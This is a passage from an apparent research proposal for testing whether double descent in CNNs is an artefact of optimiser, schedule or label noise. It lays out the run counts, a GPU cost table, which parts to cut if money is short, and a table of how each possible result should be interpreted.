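In the **tuned arm**, each width gets its own learning rate, weight decay and stopping point, chosen on the 5,000 held-out images. Trying three learning rates and five weight decays at 12 widths, for SGD and Adam at 0 and 20 per cent noise, takes 720 runs. Repeating the best setting for each width, optimiser and noise level with five seeds takes another 240. Porian and colleagues found that their own search for good settings used about as much compute as a scaling-law experiment.

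Vegesna and colleagues fitted a rule for choosing such settings in language models, and its choices stayed close to the best at 16 times the compute used to fit it. A rule fitted at a few widths could therefore replace much of the search. This would work in ridge regression, because the best penalty rises smoothly through the threshold. Nobody knows whether the best penalty also rises smoothly in these CNNs, so the widths near the threshold should still have a full search.

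A robust test would shift the threshold deliberately and compare the peak's new position with predictions. Halving the training data, for example, should move the peak to narrower networks. The number of parameters in these CNNs grows roughly with the square of the width, so if the number needed to fit the data is proportional to the number of images, the threshold should fall by a factor of √2, from a width of 9 to about 6.4. Researchers can record that prediction before training, make a second one from the training errors before looking at any test errors, and report how far each was from the observed peak. Nakkiran and colleagues moved the threshold in several ways but did not report how far the peak was from such predictions.

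Training each seed on its own randomly drawn half of the images would also show whether the peak depends on one particular training sample. Testing SGD and Adam at two noise levels and 12 widths, with five seeds per setting, takes 240 runs.

**Two other depths.** Networks with fewer and more layers, trained with one optimiser and schedule at two noise levels, take another 240 runs.

### What it would cost

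Nakkiran and colleagues give no training times, so a cost estimate has to start from the number of arithmetic operations. At width 64, training on one image takes about 1.4 billion operations, and a full run processes about 200 million images, for a total of about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations.

*Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) gives a recent price for computation. Vergnes trained a language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 65 billion tokens. The run took 43 hours on eight B200s, which are recent Nvidia GPUs, rented at about $2.90 per GPU-hour. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, each GPU performed about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour.

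At that speed, one CNN run would take less than four minutes. Real runs would take much longer, because small networks leave most of a large GPU idle. The table assumes that the CNNs reach 5 per cent of the language model's speed, or 75 minutes per run, and includes 1 per cent as a pessimistic case. It also assumes that every width takes as long as the widest, because narrow networks do less arithmetic but often run hardly any faster.

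| Part | Runs | GPU-hours at 5% | Cost at 5% | Cost at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main grid | 2,160 | 2,700 | $7,800 | $39,000 |
| SGD, ten times longer | 45 | 560 | $1,600 | $8,200 |
| Tuned arm | 960 | 1,200 | $3,500 | $17,400 |
| Half the data | 240 | 300 | $900 | $4,400 |
| Two other depths | 240 | 300 | $900 | $4,400 |
| Total | 3,645 | 5,060 | $14,700 | $73,400 |

The efficiency is a guess, but timing a few pilot runs would measure it. Training several narrow networks at once on each GPU would reduce the waste. A funded university group could afford even the pessimistic total, so cost does not explain why nobody has published such a grid.

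If money is short, the first cut should be the 10 per cent noise level. The 2019 experiments found peaks at both 10 and 20 per cent, so testing both would probably add little, and dropping the 10 per cent level saves 720 runs. Next, the runs with 20 per cent noise could use one schedule per optimiser instead of three, because noisy labels produced an epoch-wise peak under every schedule tried in 2019. That saves another 480 runs and leaves 960, which would cost $3,500 to $17,400. SGD with momentum could be cut after that.

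Seeds near the interpolation threshold should be the last to be cut, because the definition of a peak can't be applied without them. Two seeds per width may be enough far from the threshold.

### What each result would mean

The table matches possible results to the senses in which people call double descent an artefact. Each verdict applies to this network and dataset.

| Result | Sense of "artefact" | Verdict |
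|---|---|---|
| Peak on audited labels with all four optimisers and all schedules | Needs a special training protocol, or added label noise | Refuted in both senses |
| Adam gives a peak on audited labels; SGD gives one only after longer training | Needs a special training protocol | Partly supported: the protocol affects how closely the network fits, but the close fit causes the peak |
| Adam gives a peak; SGD has lower test error at the same training loss | Needs a special training protocol | Supported |
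| Peak with added wrong labels, none on audited labels under any protocol | Needs added label noise | Supported |
| Peak in loss but not in classification error | Depends on the measure of error | Supported |
| Peak in the fixed arm, none in the tuned arm | Absent from careful practice | Supported |
| Peak in both arms | Absent from careful practice | Refuted |
| Test error forms a single U against a complexity measure chosen in advance | Second descent depends on the horizontal axis | Supported |
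| Networks with equal complexity have clearly different test errors | Second descent depends on the horizontal axis | Refuted for that measure |

The two rows on complexity need a measure that works with cross-entropy loss, which rules out the effective number of parameters as Jeffares and colleagues developed it. Researchers could instead use effective dimensionality or the logarithm of path-norm, though effective dimensionality is unlikely to give a single U-shaped curve.

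The half-data runs test the standard explanation, which links the peak to the interpolation threshold. If the peak moves to about the predicted width, that supports the explanation. If the threshold moves but the peak does not, the explanation is wrong for these networks, and both sides would need a new one for the rise in test error.

Several rows could be true together. The scattered evidence suggests that the optimiser might matter on audited labels but make no difference with 20 per cent noise. If so, the peak would look robust to someone who tested the optimiser only on noisy labels and like an artefact to someone who used only audited ones. The crossed grid would show both results.

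A missing peak would need more careful interpretation than a visible one. If SGD shows no peak after the longer runs but its training loss is still falling, the test has not settled whether SGD produces one. If the loss has levelled off near zero and test error is still flat to within one percentage point across widths, the peak is absent or too small to matter when choosing a width.

Adding a second dataset would then be more useful than adding a fifth optimiser. CIFAR-100 is the obvious choice, since Nakkiran and colleagues and Maddox and colleagues disagree about it and its labels contain many more mistakes. A small language model trained repeatedly on a fixed text could follow, provided that the researchers locate the threshold from training loss instead of the peak in test loss, which Fraij and Dauncey used. They would also have to publish each run's settings in full. *(Mis)Fitting*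 (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that authors often leave out details needed to reproduce their results.
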